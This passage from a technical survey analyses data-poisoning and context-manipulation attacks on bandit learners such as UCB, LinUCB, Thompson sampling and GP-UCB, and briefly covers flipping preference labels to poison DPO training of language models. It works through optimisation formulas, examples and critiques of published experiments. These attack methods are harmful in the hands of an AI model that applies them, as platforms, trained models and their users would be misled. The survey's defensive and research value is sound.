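All the experiments in these papers use simulated learners, and none tests a live recommender, an advertising system or a service that uses a bandit to route requests between language models. Even the MovieLens runs take only the average ratings from real users and generate the feedback at random. Xu and colleagues cite click fraud in advertising and fake hotel reviews as reasons to study such attacks. These frauds are real, but they are not evidence that anyone has steered a deployed bandit learner towards a chosen arm.

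Zeng and colleagues (2025) list several ways their simulated learner is easier to fool than a platform might be. It accepts all feedback without filtering or auditing, and it ignores who submitted each record. A platform that linked ratings to accounts could notice a group of accounts that rates only a restaurant's competitors, and rates them all badly.

The simulated learner also receives genuine feedback only on the arm it has just pulled. But on a restaurant platform, diners also rate places they found on their own, and those ratings dilute the fake ones. If the number of such ratings grows more slowly than T, the attacker can compensate by injecting more fake records at the start. If they arrive at a constant rate, the number of fake records may have to grow in proportion to T.

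## Poisoning logged data before the learner updates

If a news site updates its learner only at night, an attacker who gains access to the stored records before the update can see the whole batch, including how often the learner pulled each arm. The smallest effective edit then mostly raises the target arm's rewards, which online attackers do not change.

In Liu and Shroff's version of this attack, the learner plays T rounds, and the attacker then adds a change e_t, positive or negative, to each stored reward. The attacker solves

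minimise Σ e_t², subject to P(learner pulls the target arm in round T + 1) ≥ 1 − δ

The solution is the edit with the smallest Euclidean norm.

### The cheapest edit with two arms

Suppose a batch of 1,000 records holds 990 pulls of arm A and 10 pulls of the target arm B, and the attacker has to close a difference of 0.5 between their averages. Within each arm, the smallest sum of squares comes from spreading the change evenly over the records. Raising B's average by u and lowering A's by 0.5 − u then gives a sum of squares of

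10·u² + 990·(0.5 − u)²

This is smallest when 10·u = 990·(0.5 − u), so u = 0.495. The attacker adds 0.495 to each of B's ten rewards and subtracts 0.005 from each of A's 990.

| Edit | Sum of absolute changes | Euclidean norm |
|---|---|---|
| Lower A by 0.5 | 495 | 15.7 |
| Raise B by 0.5 | 5 | 1.58 |
| Raise B by 0.495 and lower A by 0.005 | 9.9 | 1.57 |

Changing A's rewards barely reduces the norm of the changes and nearly doubles the sum of their absolute values. If the rewards were clicks, the attacker could get the same result by changing five of B's non-clicks to clicks.

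The number of records is already fixed, so this attacker, unlike Jun and colleagues' online attacker, doesn't have to keep B's average up as genuine rewards come in later. The learner rarely pulled B during the day because B looked inferior, so B's average is based on only ten records and is easy to change.

### How long the edit lasts

The edit only has to work until the next update. Suppose the site refits on all its records so far, using a learner that picks the arm with the higher average. After the first edit, the learner pulls B all the next day. The 1,000 genuine rewards from those pulls bring B's average to only 0.005 above its unpoisoned level, so the attacker has to close a difference of 0.49 again. B now has 1,010 records, so the smallest possible norm of the edit is about 11, seven times that of the first night. The smallest possible sum of absolute changes rises from 5 to about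 485.

An attacker who wants a lasting effect could instead lower A's 990 rewards on the first night, for a total change of 495. As long as the learner keeps choosing B, A's average stays the same and the attacker doesn't need to make further edits. The advice for online attacks therefore applies again when the attack has to last beyond one update.

Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested an attacker who can add records only once, before a million rounds of play. They used MovieLens ratings, with five genuine records per film. The target was *Glitter*, which had 11 likes in 669 ratings. UCB chose *Glitter* in every round after deployment. According to their formulas, the attack needs about 125,000 fake records with ten films, or one for every eight rounds. When an attacker instead lowered the other films' rewards during play, within the valid range, the learner still chose those films in nearly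 half the rounds. Their analysis of how many fake records are needed assumes that the genuine log is small. A larger log would make averages harder to move, but it would also shrink the exploration bonuses that the attacker has to overcome, and they leave open which effect is stronger.

### The programs for epsilon-greedy, UCB and Thompson sampling

Liu and Shroff use the same objective for all three learners and change only the constraint. As before, m_a is arm a's poisoned average, N_a is its number of records and ξ is a small margin.

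**Epsilon-greedy.** For every other arm a, the attacker needs

m_target ≥ m_a + ξ

With five arms and an exploration probability of 1/t, the learner has only a 0.08% chance of randomly exploring another arm in round 1,001.

**UCB.** The constraint compares indices:

m_target + 3σ·√(log(T+1)/N_target) ≥ m_a + 3σ·√(log(T+1)/N_a) + ξ

Editing rewards does not change the number of records, so the allowances are constants in the program. In the two-arm example with σ = 0.1, they are 0.25 for B and 0.03 for A, so the attacker has to close a gap of 0.28 instead of 0.5.

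**Thompson sampling.** With the usual normal posteriors, the constraint is

Σ_{a ≠ target} Φ( (m_a − m_target) / (σ·√(1/N_a + 1/N_target)) ) ≤ δ

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Each term is the probability that arm a's draw exceeds the target's. The sum is at least as large as the probability that any arm beats the target, so the attacker may change the rewards slightly more than necessary. In return, the constraint is convex and standard software can solve the program.

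The constraints for epsilon-greedy and UCB are linear, so both programs are ordinary quadratic programs. All three programs always have a solution, because Liu and Shroff let rewards take any value. With more than two arms, the smallest edit against epsilon-greedy or UCB raises the target to some level and lowers only the arms that would still be above it. The total added to the target's rewards equals the total removed from the others, as in the two-arm example, where both totals are 4.95.

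Liu and Shroff's constraint has σ³ where the formula above has σ, because they divide the posterior's centre by σ². *Thompson Exploration with Best Challenger Rule in Best Arm Identification* (2023) gives the general posterior under the Jeffreys prior, which Liu and Shroff also assume. For normal rewards, a centre of m_a/σ² belongs to the posterior of the mean divided by σ², whose variance is 1/(σ²·N_a). Liu and Shroff, probably by mistake, combine that centre with σ²/N_a, the posterior variance of the undivided mean. At σ = 0.1, their constraint makes the lead that the target needs 100 times too small.

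### Success rates and effort ratios

Liu and Shroff ran 1,000 trials with five arms, σ = 0.1 and batches of 1,000 rounds. The target arm's mean reward was 0, and the other means were random values between 0 and 1. Every attack succeeded. The poisoning effort ratio, which is the norm of the changes divided by the norm of the original rewards, stayed below 10% for epsilon-greedy, 2% for UCB and 5% for Thompson sampling.

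For epsilon-greedy, this ratio mainly reflects how rarely the target appears in the log. The learner pulls the best arm, with mean μ*, in most rounds, so the original rewards have a norm of about μ*·√1,000. Raising the target's average from 0 to μ* requires changes with a norm of about μ*·√N_target. The ratio is therefore roughly √(N_target/1,000), which is 3% for one record of the target and 10% for ten. The same attack on a larger batch would usually have a smaller ratio.

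UCB has the lowest ratio because each pull lowers the chosen arm's allowance, which keeps the arms' indices close together. When the batch ends, the target's index is only slightly below the highest, so a small edit can put it first.

If the simulations used the printed posterior, the figure for Thompson sampling is somewhat too low. Suppose the target has one record and the best arm has a mean of 0.8, the average for the best of four random means. The attacker has to raise the target's reward by about 0.8 to close the gap. To win with probability 95%, the target also needs a lead over the best arm of about 0.16 under the usual posterior, compared with 0.002 under the printed one. This would make the edit about a fifth larger and raise the limit from 5% to roughly 6%. The relative increase would be greater if the gap were smaller.

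### Contexts, ridge regression and LinUCB

A contextual learner, such as MSN's, receives a context x before each choice. The context is a vector of d features of the visitor. In the linear model, arm a's expected reward is the inner product x·θ_a, where θ_a is that arm's vector of unknown weights.

The learner estimates these weights by ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty λ on large weights. Let X_a be the matrix whose rows are the contexts in which the learner pulled arm a, and let y_a be the rewards it received. The estimate is

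θ̂_a = V_a⁻¹·X_aᵀ·y_a, where V_a = X_aᵀX_a + λI

LinUCB, a standard algorithm for news recommendation, then gives every arm a score and pulls the arm with the highest:

score of arm a = x·θ̂_a + α_a·√(xᵀ·V_a⁻¹·x)

The first term is the predicted reward. The second is an allowance for uncertainty, which is large when the arm has few records from similar visitors. If every visitor's only feature equals 1, the prediction is the arm's average reward shrunk slightly towards 0, and the square root is 1/√(N_a + λ). LinUCB then works much like UCB. LinUCB's α_a is the constant 1 + √(½·log(2/δ)), about 2.4 for δ = 0.05. A related algorithm, OFUL, uses an α_a that grows slowly with the amount of data.

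Ma, Jun and colleagues (2018), in *Data Poisoning Attacks in Contextual Bandits*, developed an offline attack that works on both. The attacker picks a target context x* as well as a target arm. For example, it might want the site to show a particular article to visitors with a certain political leaning. It minimises the sum of squared changes to the stored rewards, subject to

score of target arm at x* ≥ score of arm a at x* + ξ, for every other arm a

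This is again a quadratic program with linear constraints, because the predictions are linear in the rewards and the allowances do not depend on the rewards. To attack several contexts at once, the attacker repeats the constraints for each context.

### Which stored rewards to change

Changing the reward of a stored record with context x_i by e_i changes that arm's prediction at x* by

(x*ᵀ·V_a⁻¹·x_i)·e_i

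The expression in brackets is the record's weight. The cheapest way to move a prediction is to change each reward in proportion to its weight. Suppose the target arm has three records, λ = 1 and x* = (1, 0). To raise the prediction by 0.5, the attacker makes these changes:

| Stored context | Weight | Change to the reward |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.39 | +0.85 |
| (0.8, 0.6) | 0.27 | +0.57 |
| (0, 1) | −0.08 | −0.17 |

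The attacker raises the rewards of the two visitors who resemble the target. It lowers the third visitor's reward so that the regression attributes more of the second visitor's reward to the first feature.

Ma and colleagues tested the attack on OFUL in 100 trials with five arms, ten features, 1,000 records and σ = 0.1. The target was always the arm with the lowest score at x*, and every attack succeeded. In one representative trial, the scores at x* were:

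| | Arm 1 | Arm 2 (target) | Arm 3 | Arm 4 | Arm 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.204 | 0.097 | 0.959 | 0.507 | 0.818 |
| After | 0.204 | 0.605 | 0.604 | 0.507 | 0.604 |

The attacker raised the target arm's average reward and lowered those of arms 3 and 5 until they met just above 0.6. Arms 1 and 4 were already lower, so it left them unchanged. Unlike in the two-arm example, much of the change came from lowering the competitors' rewards. The log came from a random rule that only mildly favoured high rewards, so the target arm was not especially rare in the data.

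The median effort ratio, which is a ratio of norms, was 0.26. An attacker could reach it by changing every reward by 26% of its size or, if all rewards were equally large, by changing about 7% of them by their full size. Ma and colleagues interpret the ratio as the attacker manipulating about 26% of the rewards, but it doesn't measure the share of rewards changed.

### Contexts that no edit can reach

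Sometimes no change to the rewards can make the learner choose the target arm at x*. Ma and colleagues prove that this happens exactly when some other arm a meets two conditions:

1. x* is orthogonal to every stored context of both the target arm and arm a. In other words, it lies in the null space of both matrices.
2. The target's allowance at x* is smaller than arm a's allowance plus ξ.

Under the first condition, both predictions are 0 whatever the stored rewards are, so the choice between the two arms depends only on the allowances. Under the second, the target arm's allowance is too small for it to win by the required margin.

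Suppose one feature marks visitors who use a tablet, and the site has never shown either of two articles to a tablet user. The attacker can't affect the comparison between those articles for a visitor whose only non-zero feature is the tablet one. A single record of a tablet user being shown either article would let the attacker change it.

Collecting more data can therefore make more contexts attackable. Ma and colleagues note that with abundant data, the zero vector is usually the only context that can't be attacked. However, the theorem allows rewards of any size. When rewards are clicks, a successful edit may be impossible even if neither article's records are orthogonal to x*.

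### Flipping clicks in the Yahoo log

Ma and colleagues also attacked OFUL using a log of visits to Yahoo's front page from the morning of 1 May 2009. The site had 20 candidate articles, and six features described each visitor. The attacker could edit the first 8,000 visits, and later visits served as test data.

Because clicks must be 0 or 1, finding the smallest edit is a combinatorial problem. Ma and colleagues first solved the quadratic program with each poisoned reward allowed to take any value between 0 and 1. They then rounded the results to 0 or 1, trying 10,000 thresholds and keeping the one that needed the fewest flips while still making OFUL choose the target. This method does not guarantee the smallest possible number of flips.

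The attacks targeted three contexts: the most frequent in the test data, one of medium frequency, and the least frequent. All three succeeded.

| Target context | Test visits with this context | Rewards flipped | Effort ratio | Test visits with a changed choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most frequent | 5,508 | 82 | 0.572 | 53.9% |
| Middle | 106 | 9 | 0.189 | 7.5% |
| Least frequent | 1 | 19 | 0.275 | 50.4% |

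The attacker flipped at most 1% of the 8,000 rewards, but the effort ratios are high because clicks were rare. For clicks, the squared ratio is the number of flips divided by the number of original clicks, which gives about 251 original clicks in all three rows. The 82 flips therefore increased the site's total clicks by about a third, all on one article. An article with an average share of the log would have had 400 visits, so 82 extra clicks would have raised its click rate by about 20 percentage points, on a site where the average was 3%. Anyone who checked click rates by article would probably have noticed.

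In all three attacks, the attacker only changed non-clicks on the target article into clicks. Lowering the other articles' rewards would have meant erasing clicks on up to 19 articles, most of whose rewards were already 0.

The paper's visit counts contain an error. It gives 243,667 visits in total and 163,667 in the test data, but removing 8,000 from the total leaves 235,667. The test data affects the last column of the table but not the flip counts.

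### Side effects on other visitors

The attacker targets one context, but changing an arm's estimated weights also changes the rewards predicted for that arm in other contexts. Ma and colleagues define the side effect fraction as the share of contexts in which the attack changes the learner's choice. In the Yahoo experiment, the attack on a context that appeared once in the test data changed the article chosen for half of all test visits. The attacks on the most and least frequent contexts had the same target article and flipped some of the same rewards, which helps explain why their side effects were similar.

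A publisher who wants as many readers as possible would welcome these side effects, but someone trying to reach one group unnoticed would not. The side effects also help the site detect the attack, because an article that suddenly appears for half of all visitors is easy to spot.

In simulations with random unit vectors as contexts, the side effect fraction depended much more on the number of features than on the number of arms. With two features, the median stayed between 22% and 32% as the number of arms grew. With five arms, the median fell from 43.5% to 9.0% and then to 3.5% as the number of features increased. Random vectors with many features are nearly orthogonal, so an edit aimed at one context barely affects the predictions for most others. Real visitors tend to share features, so adding features might reduce side effects less in a real system.

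### Attacks on reward models and preference labels

Some offline systems log the data to be scored and use a separate model to compute the rewards. *Efficient Adversarial Attacks on High-Dimensional Offline Bandits* (Hosseini, Najafi and Soleymani Baghshah, 2026) studies bandits that compare image generators this way. Each arm is a generator, pulling it means taking its next stored image, and the reward is a score from a neural network with publicly available weights. The attacker can read the log but changes only the network's weights, before the bandit runs.

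For a linear scoring model, the smallest change that forces UCB to follow a chosen sequence of pulls again solves a quadratic program. After the opening pulls, each round adds one constraint per competing arm, for a total of (T − K)(K − 1). If the images have more dimensions than the program has constraints and their distributions are non-degenerate, a solution exists with probability 1. Under stronger assumptions, the required change shrinks at least as fast as 1/√d, up to logarithmic factors, where d is the number of dimensions.

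This bound also grows faster than T. With 100 rounds, three arms and 1,000 dimensions, it is about 100 times the norm of the original weights, ignoring an unspecified constant. It explains why extra dimensions help the attacker, but it is too large to explain why the changes in the experiments were so small. Hosseini and colleagues tested five image generators on 30 prompts, with two widely used scoring models. For a randomly chosen prompt, the attack had about an 80% chance of succeeding at least 90% of the time. In a separate test, even large random changes to the weights had almost no effect.

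Shuffling part of the log before running the bandit made the attack much less successful, because the attacker had computed the change for a particular order of images. Shuffling would not stop the attacks by Liu and Shroff or by Ma and colleagues, because averages and ridge regression do not depend on the order of the records.

*Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* applies a similar idea to data for training language models. Each record states which of two responses a person preferred. As with the Yahoo clicks, the attacker can only flip a record's label or leave it alone. The training method is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which fits a model directly to these comparisons. For a simplified, log-linear model, flipping one label shifts the gradient of the training loss by a vector that doesn't depend on the model's current parameters. The attacker therefore looks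 for the smallest set of labels whose vectors add up to the required shift. Deciding whether any suitable set exists is NP-hard in general, meaning that no known algorithm can do it efficiently in every case.

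## Attacks on the rewards and contexts of linear contextual bandits

In a contextual bandit, the best arm depends on the visitor. An article about tax may have an expected reward of 0.6 for one visitor and 0.1 for another, so an online attacker has to make the target arm look best for every kind of visitor. The attacker can do this by altering the rewards, as in the attacks on plain bandits, or the features that the learner sees before it chooses an arm.

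Garcelon and colleagues study both attacks in the linear model, with every expected reward x·θ_a above 0 and at most 1. Because the arms don't share weights, lowering one arm's rewards doesn't change the predictions for the target arm.

### Contextual ACE

ACE estimates each arm's mean from the clean rewards. In the contextual version, the attacker instead runs its own ridge regression on the clean rewards and uses the prediction for the current visitor. Let p_a(x) be this prediction for arm a, and let w_a(x) be its confidence width, which has the same form as LinUCB's allowance for uncertainty. With high probability, the true expected reward lies between p_a(x) − w_a(x) and p_a(x) + w_a(x) for all arms and contexts. When the learner pulls a non-target arm a, the attacker subtracts

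p_a(x) + w_a(x) − (1 − γ)·[p_target(x) − w_target(x)]

from the reward, but never less than 0 or more than 1. The parameter γ, between 0 and 1, sets the margin.

Suppose one visitor has a prediction of 0.6 and a width of 0.10 for arm A, and a prediction of 0.2 and a width of 0.05 for the target. With γ = 0.22, the attacker subtracts 0.70 − 0.78 × 0.15, or about 0.58. For another visitor, with the same widths but predictions of 0.1 for A and 0.4 for the target, the formula gives a negative number, so the attacker changes nothing.

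As long as the confidence widths hold, the poisoned expected reward is at most 1 − γ times the target's. The margin therefore doesn't vanish as data accumulate, as it does in the original ACE, but the poisoned rewards still drift.

Garcelon and colleagues therefore prove their general theorem for no-regret learners only for the stationary version of the attack, which replaces non-target rewards with mean-0 noise. With contexts, the theorem's guarantee is weak if some visitors have almost no interest in the target, because pulling another arm for them adds almost nothing to the learner's regret. LinUCB pulls non-target arms at most on the order of K·(d·log T)²/margin² times, where d is the number of features. This bound grows with the square of log T, although the paper's abstract gives the attack cost as O(log T).

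The experiments ran for a million rounds on synthetic problems with ten arms and 30 features, on MovieLens, and on Jester, a public collection of joke ratings. LinTS (linear Thompson sampling) draws a weight vector for each arm instead of a mean. The table shows the share of rounds in which each learner pulled the target arm.

| Learner | Data | No attack | Contextual ACE | Stationary version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
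| LinUCB | Synthetic | 8.7% | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| LinUCB | Jester | 2.4% | 92.1% | 86.2% |
| LinUCB | MovieLens | 2.5% | 94.5% | 93.2% |
| LinTS | Synthetic | 9.2% | 99.9% | 97.8% |
| LinTS | Jester | 2.3% | 97.7% | 78.5% |
| LinTS | MovieLens | 3.0% | 99.0% | 84.6% |

The attack with the weaker guarantee did at least as well in every case, probably because its early confidence widths are very large. The attacker therefore begins by subtracting the full 1, which pushes expected rewards below 0. The stationary version never pushes them below 0, so the arms are nearly tied for users who dislike the target joke or film.

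Epsilon-greedy pulled the target arm in more than 99.9% of rounds under both attacks on all three datasets, which is more than the stated exploration probability of 1/√t allows. Over a million rounds, this schedule produces about 2,000 random pulls. In the ten-arm problems, about 1,800 of those would go to non-target arms, but the reported number of non-target pulls is below 200, which would fit a schedule with a tenth of the exploration.

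### Gaussian process bandits

Some learners choose from infinitely many arms whose rewards follow no linear rule. An engineer tuning a machine-learning model, for example, can try any learning rate x, and the model's performance f(x) is an unknown smooth function of x. A Gaussian process gives every rate a predicted reward and an uncertainty, both based mostly on trials of similar rates. GP-UCB then tries the rate for which the prediction plus a multiple of the uncertainty is highest. Here x is the arm itself, and there is no visitor.

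Han and Scarlett (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks on Gaussian Process Bandits*, study an attacker who wants the learner to sample from a target region. The attacker alters rewards so that the learner sees a different function g, which is lower than f outside the region. Their theorem has three conditions:

1. Every point within Δ of g's maximum lies in the target region, and g equals f at all these points.
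2. The two functions never differ by more than B₀.
3. g satisfies the smoothness bound that the learner assumes for f.

Suppose that, without an attack, the learner samples at most N₀ points whose values are more than Δ below the maximum. The attacker then changes the rewards by at most B₀·N₀ in total, and if N₀ grows more slowly than T, the learner samples from the target region in almost every round. The same argument underlies the oracle attack on finitely many arms, with the number of inferior pulls in place of N₀. For sufficiently smooth functions, N₀ grows slowly with T under GP-UCB, for example as √T or T^0.1. It doesn't grow with T under a related algorithm that permanently discards points once their upper confidence bound falls below another point's lower confidence bound.

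Bandits with independent arms have no equivalent of the smoothness condition. The learner's guarantee doesn't cover functions that fall too steeply, so the attacker cannot cut f off sharply at the edge of the region. Han and Scarlett subtract smooth bumps instead. A bump's contribution to the smoothness measure is proportional to its height and grows as a power of 1/width, so a steeper bump uses up more of the bound.

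The first condition also restricts the choice of region. Since g equals f all around g's highest point, that point must be a local peak of f too. If f just rises across the region towards a higher peak outside it, the theorem doesn't apply. Han and Scarlett stress that their conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so an attack may still work in that case.

An attacker who knows f can limit the bumps to peaks that are higher than the target's. One who doesn't know f has to lower the rewards everywhere outside the region by roughly the same amount, which resembles the constant attack on finitely many arms.

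### Stretching the contexts

An attacker who alters contexts acts before the learner chooses an arm and can't change the reward. Garcelon and colleagues designed such an attack on LinUCB. The attacker knows all of LinUCB's parameters and computes which arm LinUCB would pull for the visitor's true context x. If that arm is a target, the attacker leaves the context unchanged. Otherwise, the attacker multiplies every feature by a factor κ greater than 1.

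1. LinUCB still pulls the same arm, because stretching the context multiplies every arm's score by κ.
2. The visitor hasn't changed, so the reward is genuine and averages x·θ_a.
3. LinUCB records this reward next to κx. A modest reward for such a large context suggests small weights, so the regression estimates about θ_a/κ instead of θ_a.
4. For later visitors with unaltered contexts, LinUCB predicts about 1/κ of the arm's true reward. The allowance shrinks by the same factor, because large features look like strong evidence.

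The attacker needs a positive lower bound r₀ on the target's expected reward and sets κ = 2/r₀. Expected rewards are at most 1, so the predictions for non-target arms fall to about r₀/2 or less. If r₀ is 0.2, the attacker multiplies contexts by 10, and an arm with an expected reward of 0.6 appears to yield 0.06. An advertiser could estimate r₀ from earlier campaigns for its own product.

The cost of one change is the Euclidean distance between the true and altered contexts. For example, changing (0.5, 0.3) to (5, 3) has a cost of about 5.2. Garcelon and colleagues bound both the number of non-target pulls and the total cost by a multiple of (log T)³. The last line of their proof gives (log T)², which is tighter than their stated bound but still larger than the logarithmic cost they claim in the text.

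This guarantee requires that stretched contexts be no longer than L, the maximum length LinUCB allows for. With r₀ = 0.2, every genuine context would have to be no longer than L/10. When contexts are longer, the attacker stretches them only up to L, and no bound on the cost is known.

The proof also depends on the attacker predicting LinUCB's choice exactly. If a learner chooses at random, it may pull the target even after the attacker stretches a context, and that pull lowers the estimate of the target's own weights. The experiments used target sets containing 30% of the arms, and the table shows how often the learner pulled a target arm.

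| Learner | Synthetic: before → after | Jester: before → after | MovieLens: before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| LinUCB | 28.9% → 98.6% | 26.6% → 98.4% | 31.1% → 99.6% |
| Epsilon-greedy | 25.7% → 89.7% | 25.9% → 99.9% | 31.8% → 99.9% |
| LinTS | 27.2% → 30.9% | 26.1% → 97.3% | 33.2% → 98.8% |

Garcelon and colleagues conclude that the two randomised learners, epsilon-greedy and LinTS, are more robust than LinUCB, but only the results on synthetic data support this. On that data, the attack on LinTS failed and its cost grew linearly. On the real ratings, epsilon-greedy was slightly easier to attack than LinUCB, and LinTS was almost as easy.

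An extreme version works on learners that update in batches. The attacker edits the first batch so that each non-target arm has one record per feature axis, with a very long context along that axis and a reward of 0. With high probability, LinUCB then pulls the target in every later round. The contexts must have a length of order √T. For a million rounds, ten features and r₀ = 0.2, they would be more than 10,000 times as long as the longest genuine context, so a simple range check would stop them.

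### Attacking one user

Encryption usually protects the connection between a website and its visitors, so an attacker can't easily alter every context. Garcelon and colleagues therefore also consider malware on a single user's device. The malware can change the context the site receives by editing cookies and browsing history, but it can't forge a purchase.

Let x† be this user's true context. The attacker looks for the smallest change y that makes LinUCB pull a target arm:

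minimise ‖y‖, subject to the highest target score at x† + y ≥ the highest non-target score at x† + y, plus ξ

Here ξ is a small positive margin. Unlike the stretching attack, this attack isn't meant to corrupt the learner's estimates. The attacker has to change the context again on most visits, so the total attack cost grows linearly with the number of visits.

Sometimes no change to the context can give the target arm the highest predicted reward. An example that ignores uncertainty has three non-target arms with weights (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 0). A target with weights (0.4, 0.4) is a weighted average of these three, so in every context its predicted reward is the same weighted average of theirs and can never be strictly the highest. A target with weights (0.6, 0.6) lies outside the triangle formed by the other three, and its predicted reward is the highest whenever the two features are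 positive and similar in size. If the user's true context is (1, 0.2), the smallest change that achieves this moves the context to just beyond (0.79, 0.52), a distance of about 0.39.

LinUCB represents its uncertainty about each arm's weight vector as an ellipsoid of plausible vectors. By the theorem, the attack is feasible exactly when some target arm's ellipsoid contains a point outside the convex hull of the non-target ellipsoids (the smallest convex set containing them all). Having few records of a target arm helps the attacker, because the arm's ellipsoid is then large and more likely to extend beyond the hull. The theorem allows any vector as a context, so a feasible attack could still produce a context that no real user could have.

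Finding the smallest change is a non-convex problem. A convex relaxation replaces the target's optimistic score with its plain prediction. The relaxed problem is faster to solve, but it has no solution in some cases where the original problem has one.

Against LinTS, the attacker can only make the target likely to win. It asks for a probability of at least 1 − δ, which has no simple formula, and instead limits each non-target arm's chance of beating the target to δ divided by the number of such arms. This gives a convex constraint on the target's predicted lead:

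(x† + y)·(θ̂_target − θ̂_a) ≥ ξ + z·(standard deviation of the difference between the two draws at x† + y)

where z is the normal quantile for that probability. Uncertainty about the target now works against the attacker, because a rarely pulled target has widely scattered draws and needs a larger lead.

The experiments used 100 possible contexts, and the target was the worst arm for the attacked user. Without an attack, the learners pulled this arm less than 0.4% of the time.

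| Attack | Synthetic | Jester | MovieLens |
|---|---|---|---|
| LinUCB, original problem | 88.3% | 99.98% | 99.99% |
| LinUCB, relaxed problem | 13.8% | 97.8% | 4.1% |
| Epsilon-greedy | 99.98% | 99.95% | 99.97% |
| LinTS, relaxed problem | 18.2% | 80.5% | 5.6% |

The attack on LinTS used δ = 5%, so a solution would have made LinTS choose the target arm at least 95% of the time. The 5.6% success rate means that the relaxed problem usually had no solution, not that LinTS would resist a better attack. Garcelon and colleagues attribute the good results on Jester to its geometry, since only 5% of its arms' weight vectors lie inside the convex hull of the others, compared with 8% for MovieLens and 20% for the synthetic data. The difference between 5% and 8% seems too small to explain why the relaxed attack on LinUCB worked 98% of the time on Jester and 4% on MovieLens.

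### A bandit that learns how to attack

Neural contextual bandits predict rewards with a neural network, so stretching a context no longer has a predictable effect. *An Adversarial Nested Bandit Approach for Neural Contextual Bandits* (Telikani and Gandomi, 2026) describes an attacker that observes only the contexts and the learner's choices, not the rewards or the learner's parameters.

The attacker uses these to train a surrogate, a neural network that imitates the learner. The surrogate scores each arm by adding a multiple of its estimated uncertainty to its estimated reward, as UCB does, and turns these scores into choice probabilities. Training adjusts the network to maximise the probability it assigns to the learner's observed choices. This is a form of inverse reinforcement learning, which infers rewards from behaviour. The learner keeps changing, so the attacker retrains the surrogate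 every 100 rounds on data from the most recent 400.

To attack a round, the attacker picks the arm with the lowest estimated reward and searches for a context change that makes the surrogate likely to choose it. No feature may change by more than 0.3. The search balances three aims:

- making the learner choose the bad arm,
- keeping the altered context statistically normal,
- avoiding abrupt differences between successive changes.

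The best balance depends on the learner, and the attacker treats finding it as a separate bandit problem. Each arm is a set of three weights between 0 and 1, one for each aim, and the reward measures how well the attack went. The attacker chooses the weights with GP-UCB, the algorithm that Han and Scarlett attack.

The attacker may alter only 200 of 5,000 rounds. It scores each context by the attack's chance of success, the reward at stake and the risk of detection, and the weakest of the three determines the score. It attacks if the score is high enough compared with those of earlier rounds, given the remaining budget. The paper defines the budget as the total size of the changes, but the algorithm counts attacked rounds.

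Telikani and Gandomi tested the attack on MovieLens, Yelp restaurant ratings and a collection of real and fake news. In each round the learner had ten arms, one with a reward of 1 and nine with a reward of 0. On Yelp, the attack succeeded in 78.8% of attempts against NeuralUCB, 76.6% against Neural-LinUCB and 66.0% against the neural version of Thompson sampling. It succeeded less often against two learners designed to resist corruption, with rates of 58.2% for the linear RobustBandit and 53.4% for R-NeuralUCB, which gives suspicious records less weight. The appendix reports lower figures, including 57.8% for NeuralUCB and 41% for RobustBandit.

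The regret figures are also inconsistent. For R-NeuralUCB on Yelp with 200 attacked rounds, the paper reports a total regret of 393, 573 or 673 in different places. Each round adds at most 1 to the regret, so the attacked rounds account for at most 200 of the total, and the rest must come from ordinary mistakes or lasting damage to the learner's estimates. When the attacker altered all 5,000 rounds, it reportedly succeeded 51% of the time, which should have produced a regret of about 2,500, but the reported regret was 721.

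Comparisons within one experiment may be more informative. Regret fell from 673 to 287 when fixed, equal weights replaced the learned ones, and to 134 when the context changes were random. This suggests that choosing the weights well matters, at least in this setting. The comparison with Garcelon and colleagues' attack is less useful, because Telikani and Gandomi implemented that attack as a numerical search that resembles neither contextual ACE nor the stretching attack.

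The paper also gives a lower bound on the learner's regret, in which the main term is the number of attacked rounds times an average margin. The margin in a round is

(gap between the best arm and the target) − 2·L_h·ε

where ε is the largest allowed change to a feature and L_h limits how fast the reward function can change with the context. The bound assumes that the surrogate can represent the learner's behaviour and that the attacker spreads its attacks evenly over time. Telikani and Gandomi interpret a positive margin as meaning that the allowed change is large enough to close the gap, but it means the opposite. If ε is 0, the attacker can't change anything and the margin is at its largest. With 4% of rounds attacked, the theorem would then guarantee linear regret for a learner that nobody has disturbed, which contradicts the paper's own assumption that this learner has regret of order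 √T.

A separate theorem bounds the attacker's regret, meaning how much worse its weights perform than the best ones. The theorem assumes that the attacker's success varies smoothly with the weights and the state of play, and the bound includes a term that grows linearly with the number of attacks if the surrogate cannot match the learner exactly. The bound compares the attack only with other choices of weights, so it doesn't guarantee that any of them would mislead the learner.

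## When correlated arms make an attack impossible at low cost

Garcelon and colleagues' contextual learners keep a separate set of weights for each arm, so a poisoned reward affects the predictions for only one arm. Many systems share weights instead. A news site might describe every article by its length, topic and age, and learn one weight per feature for all articles. It can then predict the click rate of an article it has never shown. But a poisoned reward for one article also changes the predictions for the others, possibly including the one the attacker wants to promote.

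In a linear bandit, each arm a has a fixed feature vector x_a and a mean reward x_a·θ, where the unknown vector θ is the same for all arms. Suppose arm A has features (1, 0), arm B has (0, 1), and the target arm is their midpoint, (0.5, 0.5). For every θ, the target's mean is the average of the other two, so it can never be strictly the highest. If the attacker lowers A's rewards while the target's stay the same, the learner can fit both only by raising its estimate of B's mean.

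LinUCB would never pull this target, whatever rewards it received. The target's predicted reward is the average of A's and B's, and its allowance for uncertainty is smaller than the average of theirs. Its score is therefore always below the higher of A's and B's scores.

Now let the target be (1, 0), with (0, 1) as the only other arm and a true parameter of (0.3, 0.8). The attacker replaces the other arm's rewards, which average 0.8, with rewards that average 0. The learner's data then fit a parameter of (0.3, 0). The target's genuine rewards fit it too, because the first coordinate is still 0.3. An unstructured bandit always has this form, with one axis per arm, so the attacker can lower one arm's mean without changing the others.

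### The test for attackability

Wang, Xu and Wang (2021), in *When Are Linear Stochastic Bandits Attackable?*, worked out which problems are attackable. They call a problem attackable for a given target if every no-regret learner can be successfully attacked at sublinear cost. Finding one no-regret learner that resists all such attacks therefore shows that the problem is not attackable.

They split the true parameter into a part along the target's feature vector and a part at right angles to it. The part along the target is

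θ∥ = (x_target·θ / ‖x_target‖²) · x_target

The target's mean reward depends only on θ∥. The attacker can therefore replace the other part with any vector θ⊥ at right angles to x_target, and the target's genuine rewards will still fit. The best replacement solves a convex program:

maximise ε, subject to

- x_target·θ∥ ≥ x_a·(θ∥ + θ⊥) + ε, for every other arm a
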